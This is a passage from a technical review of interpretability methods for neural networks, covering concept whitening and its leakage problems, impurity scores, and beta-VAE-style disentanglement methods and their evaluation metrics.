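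ResNet18 has a modest trade-off between accuracy and concept clarity that the averages do not show. Its accuracy was about 54.0% with the module in the early and middle layers but 53.5% with it in the 16th, one percentage point below the original model. Concepts are clearest in the later layers. Going from three concepts to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, but these tests do not show how hundreds of concepts would affect it.

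### Separation between concepts

Chen and colleagues tested whether the stretching problem occurs in real networks. Using seven concepts in the 16th layer of ResNet18, they divided the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the average between images of the same concept. A ratio near 1 means that an image of a bed is about as similar to an image of an airplane as to another image of a bed.

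| 16th layer of ResNet18 | Similarity between concepts | Ratio of between to within |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Batch normalisation with a concept-classification loss | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The ordinary network's ratio of 0.94 means that the direction of an activation reveals little about which concept an image shows. With concept whitening, the activations for images of different concepts are nearly at right angles.

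The network in the middle row was trained with an extra loss to classify the concepts from the first few axes of the layer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* uses this kind of result to argue against models that only learn to predict concepts, because a layer can classify every concept correctly while its concept axes are still correlated. The comparison is somewhat harsh on this network, since the loss applied to only a few axes but the similarity was calculated over the whole layer.

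Dividing 0.05 by 0.35 also gives a rough estimate of about 0.14 for the similarity within a concept after whitening. The same calculation gives about 0.79 for the ordinary network. If an airplane's activation lay almost entirely along the airplane axis, two airplanes would have a similarity close to 1. At 0.14, most of what the layer encodes about an airplane picture must lie along other axes.

### Purity of the concept axes

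A concept axis is pure, in Chen and colleagues' sense, if images of its concept score higher on it than images of anything else. They measured this by the AUC for separating one MS COCO concept from the other 79, using images held out from training. In ResNet18, the AUC was much higher in the later layer:

| Concept | 2nd layer | 16th layer |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
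| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

They also compared the whitened axes for 14 concepts with three post-hoc alternatives. Two, TCAV and IBD, train a linear classifier on an ordinary network's activations and use the classifier's direction to represent the concept. The third uses the single filter that best separates the concept. The whitened axes were generally purer across the eight layers tested, though not for every concept and layer.

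The test may have favoured concept whitening. Chen and colleagues trained the post-hoc classifiers to distinguish crops of one object from random images in the main data set, which are whole scenes. A classifier can do this partly by recognising close-up crops, but that doesn't help in the test, where it had to distinguish crops of one object from crops of 79 others. Training the classifiers on the same contrast as the test would have made the comparison fairer.

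Duke Today's *Accurate Neural Network Computer Vision Without The ‘Black Box’* (2020), published by the researchers' university, says that in this method only one neuron controls the information about each concept. High purity shows only that the airplane axis ranks airplanes correctly, so it does not establish this claim. Later researchers directly tested what other information the axes carry.

### What "airplane" means in the second layer

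A network's second layer has processed the image too little to recognise an airplane. The module still has to assign an axis to the concept, so it uses whichever available feature best matches the examples. Chen and colleagues looked at the ten photographs that scored highest on each axis. For "airplane" in the second layer, these mostly showed a white or grey object in the middle of a blue background. The "bed" axis responded to warm colours, and the "person" axis to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. In the 16th layer, the highest-scoring photographs showed the objects themselves.

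Covering small patches of a photograph (occlusion) showed which part an axis responds to. The "horse" axis responded to shapes like horses' legs in the 12th layer and to the body in the 16th. When the main data set lacked a concept, the axis for that concept responded to similar things, such as tents for "umbrella" and wooden slats for "bench".

The same method shows how a photograph's rank on each concept axis changes with the layer that contains the module. A picture of an orange sunset ranked high on the "bed" axis in the second layer because of its warm colours. In later layers it ranked lower on that axis and higher on the "airplane" axis, perhaps because the network associates airplanes with sky. A photograph of a blue bed showed the reverse pattern. The rankings for each layer come from a separately converted network, so these changes are differences between closely related networks,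 not steps in a single computation. Duke Today instead describes them as the image travelling through the network's successive layers.

The features found in early layers also depend on how the feature map is converted to a score. When the score was the map's maximum, the "bed" axis in the second layer seemed to respond to boundaries between colours instead of warm colours. When it was the plain mean, the "person" axis responded to dense texture instead of streaks of light. The layer can represent both versions, so it is too strong to say that the network represents a bed as warm colours when the result also depends on the researchers' choice of score.

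### How much a concept contributes

An axis can represent a concept that the network never uses. To measure use, Chen and colleagues shuffle the values on one axis among the test images, so that each image receives another's value, and compare the loss before and after:

importance of concept j = (loss after shuffling axis j) / (original loss)

If shuffling raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.30, for example, the importance is 1.5. An importance of 1 means the shuffling made no difference. They calculated importance separately for several kinds of place in Places365. Shuffling "airplane" raised the loss for airfields but barely changed it for bedrooms.

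This score measures how much an axis matters, but not how the later layers use it. They might respond to a bed and a lamp together, or treat a bed as evidence only when no desk is present. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Chen, Rudin and others, acknowledges that the path from concepts to output remains a black box and that measuring importance is post hoc. It suggests that a neural additive model could replace the later layers, since its inputs would then have names. Each concept would then have its own curve, although the model would also need a way to handle the unnamed axes.

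### Skin lesions

The medical test was to classify skin lesions as malignant or not, using 9,058 images from ISIC, a public archive of skin-lesion photographs. Chen and colleagues chose two concepts, patients under 20 and lesions of at least 10 mm, because the archive already included age and size data. They trained ResNet18 with and without the module on 80% of the images.

Balanced accuracy was 72.26% with concept whitening and 71.65% without. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening may have helped because the axes of the ordinary network were very strongly correlated on these similar-looking images. But the test set had only about 1,800 images, so a gain of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

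The age axis was purer than the post-hoc alternatives, while all the methods gave about equal purity for size. Shuffling the age axis had almost no effect on the loss. The size axis was more important than about three quarters of the layer's 512 axes, but the most important was axis 76, which had no assigned concept. When Chen and colleagues covered parts of the ten images that scored highest on axis 76, it seemed to respond mainly to the borders of the lesions. Doctors consider an irregular border an important sign of melanoma, more important than size.

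Duke Today reports that the network appeared to have formed the concept of an irregular border by itself, and quotes Rudin as saying that the method had revealed a shortcoming in the data set. Chen and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. The archive has no labels for irregular borders, so they could not test whether axis 76 measures irregularity or simply responds to edges. They recommend that a doctor label the borders so that a future version could give them an axis. The alignment step does not fix the directions of the unlabelled axes, so another training run might spread the same information over several of them.

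The study still suggests a practical use for the method. It indicated that one of the chosen concepts was irrelevant and that the list lacked something the network relied on. An expert who picked plausible concepts without measuring their importance could have missed both problems.

### How much of the network stays hidden

Chen and colleagues say that explaining every step of the computation would require more constraints and make the network less flexible. They accept a partial view in return for accuracy. Duke Today likewise describes the sunset example as only a small part of what is going on.

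*Interpretable Machine Learning* lists several obstacles to a fuller view of a network. The method treats one layer at a time, and most of that layer's axes have no label. Labelling every axis in a layer with 500 would mean collecting and loading examples of 500 concepts. To label several layers, someone would also have to decide which concepts belong where, since a second layer can represent colours but not weather. Continuous properties such as age or size need a cut-off to serve as concepts, and the skin-lesion study used 20 years for age and 10 mm for size.

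Complete decorrelation can distort concepts that naturally occur together. Chen and colleagues give the example of airplanes and sky. Suppose the best linear scores for the two in some layer have a correlation of 0.6. Whitened axes must be uncorrelated, so if the two concepts share the distortion equally, each axis can have a correlation of at most 0.95 with its concept's score. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 0.85. The airplane axis then measures airplanes with some of the sky subtracted, so two equally clear airplanes will score differently if one has more sky around it.

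Chen and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement by giving related concepts a shared group of axes, which may correlate with each other but not with axes in other groups. Later versions changed the alignment in other ways. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) used only the image regions relevant to a concept. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues reserved unlabelled axes for variations within a broader concept.

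## Other information carried by whitened concept axes

A concept axis can carry information about other concepts and still pass the purity test of Chen and colleagues, which measures only how the axis ranks images. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) looks for this concept leakage in a small network trained on MNIST.

### Finding a 3 on the axis for 1

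The network classified images of the digits 1 to 6 by whether the digit was less than 4. It had five convolutional layers, the last with eight filters. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the last batch normalisation step with a concept whitening module. They aligned one axis with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out "is 3". The other six axes had no assigned concept.

Whitening reduced the correlations between axes early in training, but aligning the axes with concepts was harder. In most runs, only one of the two named axes reached a high AUC for its concept. The researchers chose to report a run in which both AUCs exceeded 0.9. That run also passed the original paper's other checks, because its axes were less correlated, and its images of different concepts less similar, than in an ordinary network.

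They then trained a second small network to recognise each of the three concepts from a single axis. It was over 95% accurate for every concept on every axis, named or unnamed. The "is 1" axis therefore carried information about whether a digit was a 3, even though that concept played no part in the alignment. Only about one image in six shows a 3, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time, but the network still made at least 70% fewer errors than that.

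### What the purity checks leave out

Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons why the checks did not detect this. One is that the AUC uses a single number per image, while each axis of a convolutional layer produces a feature map. If the convolutions in their network preserve the size of the map, pooling shrinks a 28 × 28 image to a 7 × 7 map by the last layer. Those 49 numbers form a coarse picture of the digit. Even if their average is high only for 1s, their arrangement can still distinguish a 3 from a 5.

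The other reason is that uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other. Whitening also removes correlations only between axes at the same position. Suppose the left and right halves of an image give two uncorrelated values, a and b. If one axis has the map (a, b) and another has (b, a), the axes are uncorrelated at each position, yet the second map is the first with its halves swapped.

The test shows what information an axis contains, which may be more than the network uses. In this network, pooling and averaging reduce each map to one number before the final layer, so that layer never receives the finer detail. A deeper network could use that detail. With the module in the second layer of ResNet18, for example, more than a dozen later layers have access to the full maps.

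### Misleading measures of importance

The averages alone made the decision hard to interpret. The concepts "is 1" and "is 2" are equally important to the task, because either one establishes that the digit is less than 4. But the final layer gave the "is 1" axis a weight of 0.874 and the "is 2" axis a weight of 0.056. A reader would conclude from these weights that 1s matter about 16 times as much as 2s. The network may have obtained much of its information about 2s from other axes. The weights come from one selected run, so the exact ratio means little.

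Chen and colleagues instead measure importance by shuffling an axis's values among images. Leakage can distort this measure. Shuffling the "airplane" axis also removes any information it carries about runways, so the measure can overstate the importance of airplanes. It can also understate their importance if other axes carry information about airplanes, because the network may still use those axes. The skin-lesion network did not need its axis for patients under 20, but it may still have used signs of age carried by other axes.

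### Proposed repairs

Mahinpei and colleagues suggest penalising the mutual information between axes during training. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, so the penalty would also discourage nonlinear relationships. They recommend the penalty for both named and unnamed axes, provided the concepts themselves are believed to be independent, unlike airplanes and sky.

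Even independent axes can each carry several concepts. An axis might combine "is 1" with stroke thickness and still share no information with the other axes, if none of them carries either property. The researchers therefore also want experts to help choose the concepts. In their example, "is apple" and "is grapefruit" do not predict which fruit will sell, because about half of each sells. Customers want small apples and acidic grapefruit, so an expert could replace the two concepts with "is small apple" and "is acidic grapefruit", which predict sales perfectly.

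Two simpler remedies worked poorly in tests on concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on labelled concepts. The first was to add an unlabelled unit for whatever the labelled concepts miss, much as concept whitening leaves some axes unassigned. In an artificial task with three independent concepts, two of them labelled, the extra unit did not reliably learn the third. The units for the two labelled concepts predicted the third with an AUC of nearly 0.7, whereas units that encoded only their own concepts would have scored 0.5.

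The second remedy was to replace graded concept scores with yes-or-no values, which have less room for extra information. To test its limits, Mahinpei and colleagues invented concepts with no human meaning by cutting the space of MNIST images with random planes and recording which side each image fell on. They then predicted whether a digit was even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from graded scores |
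|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Yes-or-no values leaked less, but a long list of meaningless concepts still carried a lot of information about the images. High accuracy from hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts matter to the task.

### Scores for impurity

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of check into two scores. For the oracle impurity score, a small network predicts every concept from every axis, and the resulting AUCs fill a k × k table, π(axes). A second table, π(labels), contains the AUCs for predicting each concept from the true label of every other. The score is

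(2/k) × ‖π(axes) − π(labels)‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences. It is 0 if the tables match and at most 1.

For two independent concepts, each label predicts itself perfectly and the other no better than chance, so the rows of π(labels) are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). If each axis predicts the other's concept with an AUC of 0.8, two entries differ from those of the labels by 0.3, and the score is √0.18 ≈ 0.42. The same axes would score 0 if the concepts were related, such as airplanes and sky, and their labels predicted each other with an AUC of 0.8. The score also rises when an axis carries less information about the other concept than the label does, so forcing related concepts apart may count as impurity.

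The niche impurity score measures information about concepts that is spread over several axes. For each concept, it excludes the axes most correlated with that concept and measures how well the remaining axes together predict it. The score averages these results over concepts and correlation cut-offs. A score of 0.5 means the remaining axes carry no information about the concepts, and 1 means they predict the concepts perfectly.

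Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on artificial data with five correlated concepts. In the pure version, a concept's value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. The impure version used the same ranges, but the exact value within the range revealed which of the other four concepts were present. An airplane value of 0.96 might mean "airplane, no sky", and 0.99 "airplane with sky". Both versions would get a perfect score on the original purity test, because every value for a present concept exceeds every value for an absent one. The oracle score was 0.05 for the pure version and 0.23 for the impure one, and the niche score was 0.66 for the pure version and 0.72 for the impure one.

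They then applied the scores to concept whitening, using computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Full feature maps were more impure than single-number summaries, as expected from the MNIST test. Even when summarized, individual whitened axes were at least as impure as the variables learned by methods that used no concept labels. Concept bottleneck models were the purest. A likely reason is that training a bottleneck model teaches its filters to predict the concepts, whereas concept whitening only rotates features learned for the main task.

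Neither score measures which part of an image an axis responds to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared models that relied to different degrees on pixels outside the region a concept occupies, and all of them scored as free of leakage on both measures. If every airplane in the data appears against the sky, an axis that responds only to sky could receive the same score as one that responds to airplanes. Detecting this fault requires changing parts of the image and observing the axis's response. Researchers still use both measures, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

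### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate all leakage, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model restricted to the named concepts will often be inaccurate. The skin-lesion network is an example, since its most important axis was one of the 510 that had no concept.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

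I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here I is mutual information, Y is the correct answer, X is the input, C is the set of true concept labels, and R is whatever else the representation contains. Once the concepts are known, R should be about as informative about the answer as the whole input. The second condition, localization, requires the information about each named concept to stay in its own known part of the representation, so that a person who corrects that part changes only the intended concept.

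The main evidence comes from photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts labelled. A bottleneck model limited to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, and one with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3%. The two recognised the labelled concepts about equally well. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for a species, while two training runs of the restricted model shared 4.5. To achieve this overlap, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained the larger model to predict the species after the correct values of the labelled concepts were filled in. Without that training, the overlap was 2.0.

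This argument supports leaving some axes unassigned in concept whitening. It is a weaker defense of the leakage in the MNIST test, because the paper counts information in the 500 extra units as leakage, even though those units aren't assigned a concept. Mahinpei and colleagues found other concepts on the named axes and the named concepts on other axes, which suggests that localization fails. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make correcting the concepts useless in some models. The extra training might help concept whitening too, but a developer would have to decide what a "correct" feature map looks like, which is harder than filling in a single value.

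### More concepts and larger models

Chen and colleagues trained at most nine concepts at once. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) used 21 and added a constraint that keeps a broad concept related to the narrower ones beneath it. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Hou, Xu and Chen, 2024) first trains a classifier to locate each concept in an image, then uses only those regions to choose the rotation. This should reduce the background's influence on the alignment, but it does not remove other information from the axis.

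Related concepts become harder to separate as their number grows. With two concepts whose scores have a correlation of 0.6, whitening limits each axis to a correlation of 0.95 with its own concept's score. For k concepts that all have a correlation of r with each other and share the distortion equally, the limit is

(√(1 + (k − 1)r) + (k − 1)√(1 − r)) / k

With r = 0.6, the limit is 0.82 for ten concepts and 0.70 for a hundred. Adding unassigned axes does not raise it, because the named axes must still be uncorrelated with each other.

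A layer also cannot have more concept axes than units. Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 concepts, while language models of that size typically have about 4,000 units per layer, so most of the concepts could not have their own axis. Whitening a layer that wide would also take a lot of computation. The computation needed for ordinary matrix multiplication grows with the cube of the width, so a layer eight times as wide as ResNet18's 512 units needs about 512 times as much for each multiplication.

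Every concept also needs labelled examples, though in chemistry software can often supply the labels. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) describes a version of concept whitening, developed with Proietti and others, for graph networks that predict properties of molecules. These networks treat atoms as points and chemical bonds as links. One concept is the number of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, which software can count from the formula. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies concept whitening to a family of crystals.

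No one appears to have published a test of a trained concept whitening layer in a transformer. The closest work whitens the representations of models that are already trained. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) examined 17 such models, based on a theory that a particular kind of whitening should put separable concepts at right angles. The directions found this way did not measurably improve the mapping of one representation space onto another. None of those models was trained with a whitening layer, so the result doesn't show whether training with one would work.

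## The beta-VAE, its successors and the scores for disentanglement

Concept whitening needs labelled examples, but disentanglement methods try to find the factors of variation in unlabelled images. Most of these methods modify the training objective of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Researchers usually check whether a method has found the right factors by training it on artificial images built from factors they chose.

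The best-known set of such images is dSprites, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues created to test their method in *β-VAE* (2017). Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows a white heart, oval or square on a black background. The shape has one of 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears once, so the factors are independent of each other and the set contains 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

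### Reconstruction and the KL penalty

A VAE consists of an encoder, which compresses an image x into a few latent variables, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent, and the model then draws the latent's value at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. Training maximises

average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

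The first term measures reconstruction, and is high when the decoder, given the latents z, assigns a high probability to the original pixels. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution from which the model draws the latents for image x. Under the prior, p(z), the latents are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of log(q/p) over values drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For one latent it equals

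½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

With μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the penalty is zero, but the latent is noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the latent is precise and the penalty is 3.81 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Any detail about the image that the model passes to the decoder therefore increases the penalty.

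The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues raises the price:

average of log p(x|z) − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The β-VAE objective, which multiplies the VAE's KL term by β, comes from seeking the best reconstruction while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE. With β = 4, an extra nat of KL divergence improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the pixels by more than 4 nats.

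On dSprites, a β-VAE with β = 4 learned one latent for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for scale and two for rotation. In the ordinary VAE, all but one of the latents mixed at least two factors. Higgins and colleagues found that disentanglement rises and then falls as β increases, because a model that can pass on very little information has to encode several factors in the same latents.

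### Noise as a reason to keep factors apart

The prior doesn't explain why a larger penalty should favour one latent per factor, because rotating all the latents together would leave the prior unchanged. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest that the reason is that the encoder sets the amount of noise separately for each latent, and different factors need different amounts of precision.

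For example, suppose good reconstruction requires a noise of at most 0.1 in position but tolerates 0.5 in scale. If position and scale each have their own latent, the encoder can use exactly those amounts. If both latents are instead equal mixtures of position and scale, the encoder keeps position precise with the smallest KL divergence by using a noise of 0.1 on both, which makes scale more precise than it needs to be. By the formula above, this raises the KL divergence by about 1.5 nats per image, and β multiplies the difference.

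Burgess and colleagues tested how precisely each factor should be encoded by giving a decoder the true factors of dSprites and gradually raising the amount of information it could receive. Below 5 nats, the model used all of this information for position, because most of a shape's pixels are wrong when it is misplaced. At 7.3 nats the reconstructions also had the right size, at 15.4 the right shape and at 23.8 the right rotation. Since the model was given the factors, the test shows that they differ in how much they help the decoder, but not that training will separate them.

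The same test exposes a gap in the argument. The model always divided information equally between horizontal and vertical position, so differences in precision do not explain why it would align with those axes rather than with a pair of diagonals. The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues did align with the horizontal and vertical axes. They say such alignment is common in their experience but not guaranteed.

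The order in which a β-VAE learns factors also depends on how much each one changes the pixels, which may not match how much it matters to people. An irregular border on a skin lesion changes few pixels, so a β-VAE could still omit it long after encoding the lesion's position and size. Higgins and colleagues report that models with large values of β tend to lose factors that change the pixels only slightly.

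### Three parts of the penalty

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average KL penalty into three terms. (They are not the team behind concept whitening.) Let q(z) be the distribution of the latents over the whole data set and q(zⱼ) the distribution of latent j alone. For any image and any z,

log [q(z|x)/p(z)] = log [q(z|x)/q(z)] + log [q(z)/∏q(zⱼ)] + Σ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)]

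because the added factors cancel. Averaging both sides over all images and latents gives

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first term, I(x; z), is the mutual information between images and latents, or how much information the latents carry about which image the encoder received. The second is the total correlation, which is zero only if the latents are independent. Despite its name, it measures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. The last term sums how far the distribution of each latent, taken alone, is from its prior.

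A small example shows what each term responds to. Suppose a model encodes four equally common images, a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, using two latents. Under the prior, the latents are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All values are in bits, and the last of the three terms is zero for every code in the table.

| Code | Mutual information | Total correlation | Penalty |
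|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for colour, one for shape | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both latents for colour | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One latent for colour, one random | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 4, both codes have a penalty of 8 bits, although the first is perfectly disentangled and the second stores colour twice and omits shape. Making the shape latent random reduces the first code's penalty by 4 bits, so training will drop the shape if knowing it improves reconstruction by only 3 bits. The decoder then has to output a compromise between a circle and a square, which has a blurred outline. A large β blurs images because it multiplies the mutual information term, which penalises information that the latents need for reconstruction.

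Kim and Mnih (2018) reach the same diagnosis in *Disentangling by Factorising*. They argue that penalising mutual information more than a VAE does may be neither necessary nor desirable, and propose increasing only the penalty on total correlation. In the example, this would leave the first code's penalty at 2 bits and raise the second's.

Low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih note that it is zero when every latent is pure noise. It can also be zero when the latents contain all the information but are entangled. Suppose the first latent gives the colour and the second is 1 for a red circle or a blue square and 0 otherwise. The two latents are independent and together identify the image, so this code has the same values for all three terms as the disentangled one. Yet changing the colour changes both latents. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) prove in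 *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independent factors always have entangled alternatives of this kind.

### How the successors estimate their penalties

The KL penalty has an exact formula for each image, but total correlation depends on the latents of the entire data set. The methods below differ mainly in which quantity they penalise and how they avoid a computation over all the data.

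| Method | What it adds to the VAE | How training computes it |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | A larger weight on all three terms | Exact formula for each image |
| Capacity annealing | A target for the whole KL penalty | Exact formula for each image |
| FactorVAE | A larger weight on total correlation | A second network |
| β-TCVAE | A larger weight on total correlation | A weighted sum over a batch |
| DIP-VAE | A penalty on covariances between latents | Averages over a batch |

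Burgess and colleagues proposed capacity annealing, which replaces the β penalty with 1,000 × |KL − C|. The target C starts at zero and rises to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites. At first the model can encode only position, and it adds other factors as C rises. The reconstructions become sharp because the final value of C is high. On a coloured version of dSprites, different latents controlled position, size, shape, rotation and colour, though they judged this by looking at images and report no score.

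FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell real latent vectors from shuffled ones. Shuffling takes a batch of vectors and permutes the values of each latent separately. A scale that came from one image then sits beside a position that came from another, which destroys any dependence between the latents. If the discriminator gives a vector a probability D of being real, the estimate of total correlation is the average of

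log [D/(1 − D)]

over real vectors. When the latents are independent, nobody can tell the two kinds apart, so D is 0.5 and the estimate is zero. A vector with D = 0.8 contributes ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation, but training still reduced it.

The β-TCVAE of Chen, Li and colleagues doesn't need a second network. Computing the density q(z) of a latent vector exactly would require averaging q(z|x) over all N images, which is 737,280 calculations per vector on dSprites. A small random sample of other images would give a value near zero, because q(z|x) is usually high only for the image that produced the vector. Their estimate therefore always includes that image, sums the densities for the M images in the batch and divides by N × M. The estimate is biased, but it adds no settings to tune.

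FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have the same objective in principle. The ordinary KL penalty already contains the total correlation once, so adding it again with weight γ is the same as setting β to 1 + γ in a β-TCVAE. The reported results still differ. Kim and Mnih, using convolutional networks on dSprites, found that FactorVAE scored about 0.82 on their disentanglement score and the β-VAE about 0.73 when both reconstructed images equally well. Chen, Li and colleagues used fully connected networks on the same images and found that FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE, so the choice of network can reverse the ranking.

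Chen, Li and colleagues also tried removing the penalty on mutual information, which made no significant difference. The β-VAE thus seems to harm reconstruction by raising this penalty above its usual level, and reducing it below that level brings little benefit.

DIP-VAE, by Kumar and colleagues, penalises the squared covariance between each pair of latents and the squared difference between each latent's variance and 1. Whitening imposes zero covariance and unit variance exactly. Both methods can miss nonlinear dependence.

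One version of DIP-VAE applies the penalty to the latents' means and another to the randomly drawn values. The difference matters because people usually read the means. Suppose two latents have identical means with a variance of 0.1, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9. The drawn values have a correlation of only 0.1, although the means have a correlation of 1. The penalties on total correlation also use the drawn values, so they can be low even when the means are correlated.

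### The adversarial route

InfoGAN is a method for finding factors without an autoencoder. It builds on the generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images from random numbers and a discriminator is trained to tell those images from real ones. InfoGAN sets aside some of the random numbers as a code and trains another network to recover the code from the finished image. The generator is trained to make the code recoverable, so it has to give each part of the code a visible effect. This raises the mutual information between code and image, whereas the β-VAE penalises the mutual information between image and latents.

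InfoGAN did poorly on dSprites. Higgins and colleagues measured a score of 73.5% for InfoGAN and 99.23% for the β-VAE. Kim and Mnih tried a version of InfoGAN with more stable training and gave it a three-way code for the three shapes. It learned only scale, and the code meant for shape partly captured position instead. They acknowledge that InfoGAN may be sensitive to its network design, which they did not tune extensively.

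*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) keeps InfoGAN's reward for mutual information and adds FactorVAE's discriminator to make the parts of the code independent.

### Guessing which factor stayed fixed

Every comparison above depends on a score, and all the common scores require the true factors. Higgins and colleagues compute theirs as follows:

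1. Choose a factor, such as scale.
2. Generate pairs of images that share the same scale and differ at random in everything else.
3. Encode the images and average the absolute difference in each latent over the pairs.
4. Train a linear classifier to guess from these averages which factor was the same.

If one latent represents scale, its average difference will be near zero, which makes the guess easy. The score is the classifier's accuracy. The table gives some results on dSprites.

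| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| First ten principal components of the pixels | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |

Principal components are uncorrelated weighted sums of pixels, and Higgins and colleagues say that they generally don't line up with the true factors. The components still scored 84.9%, so a representation can score fairly high without having a separate latent for each factor.

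Kim and Mnih found a more serious fault. They trained a β-VAE that represented only horizontal position, vertical position and scale, and ignored rotation. It still scored 100%, because the classifier could infer that rotation was the fixed factor whenever none of the three latents stayed constant.

Their own score, usually called the FactorVAE score, is based on batches of images that share one factor. Each batch is matched to the latent whose variance falls the most compared with its variance over the whole data set, and each latent is then assigned to the factor it is matched with most often. The score is the share of batches for which this assignment gives the correct factor. A model that ignores rotation can't score 100%, because fixing rotation doesn't reduce the variance of any latent. With four factors chosen equally often, it would score about 75%.

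On dSprites, the β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23% in the original test and about 73% in Kim and Mnih's new one, though with a different network. Across the models Kim and Mnih trained, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.444, so a model that did well on one often did only moderately on the other.

### Scores from a table of latents and factors

Other scores begin with a table that records how strongly each latent is related to each factor, then reduce the table to one number. The mutual information gap, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced, finds the two latents with the most information about a factor and divides the difference between them by the factor's entropy (the total information needed to specify it):

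gap = (information in best latent − information in second-best latent) / entropy of factor

A factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best latent carries 1.5 bits about it and the second-best carries 0.5 bits, the gap is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If both carry 1.5 bits, the gap is zero. The final score is the average gap over all factors.

The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) also compares the two best latents, but it measures how well a linear model can predict the factor from each one alone. If the best latent explains 90% of the variance in scale and the next explains 20%, the difference is 0.7.

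DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three separate scores. A set of boosted trees predicts each factor from all the latents, and a table records how important each latent was for each factor. The disentanglement score is high when each latent is important for only one factor, and the completeness score is high when each factor depends on only one latent. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. With two factors, a latent with 90% of its importance for scale and 10% for shape gets a disentanglement score of 0.53, which is 1 minus the entropy of those shares in bits.

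Modularity also measures whether each latent encodes a single factor, but it uses mutual information. If scale and shape are the only factors, a latent that has 1 bit of mutual information with scale and 0.5 bits with shape scores 1 − (0.5/1)² = 0.75.

### One model, two verdicts

The same representation can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose images vary in size and colour, each with four equally common values. The table compares three ways of storing them.

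| Representation | Mutual information gap | DCI disentanglement | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for size, one for colour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of size, one latent for colour | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| One latent for both, one unused | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the sizes and colours are numbered from 0 to 3, and one latent equals 4 × size + colour. Each of its 16 values identifies one size and one colour. This latent carries the full 2 bits about each factor and the other latent carries none, so the mutual information gap is perfect. But moving the latent from 7 to 8 changes the size from 1 to 2 and the colour from 3 to 0, whereas a disentangled latent should change only one factor. The modularity in this row leaves out the unused latent because the formula is undefined for it.

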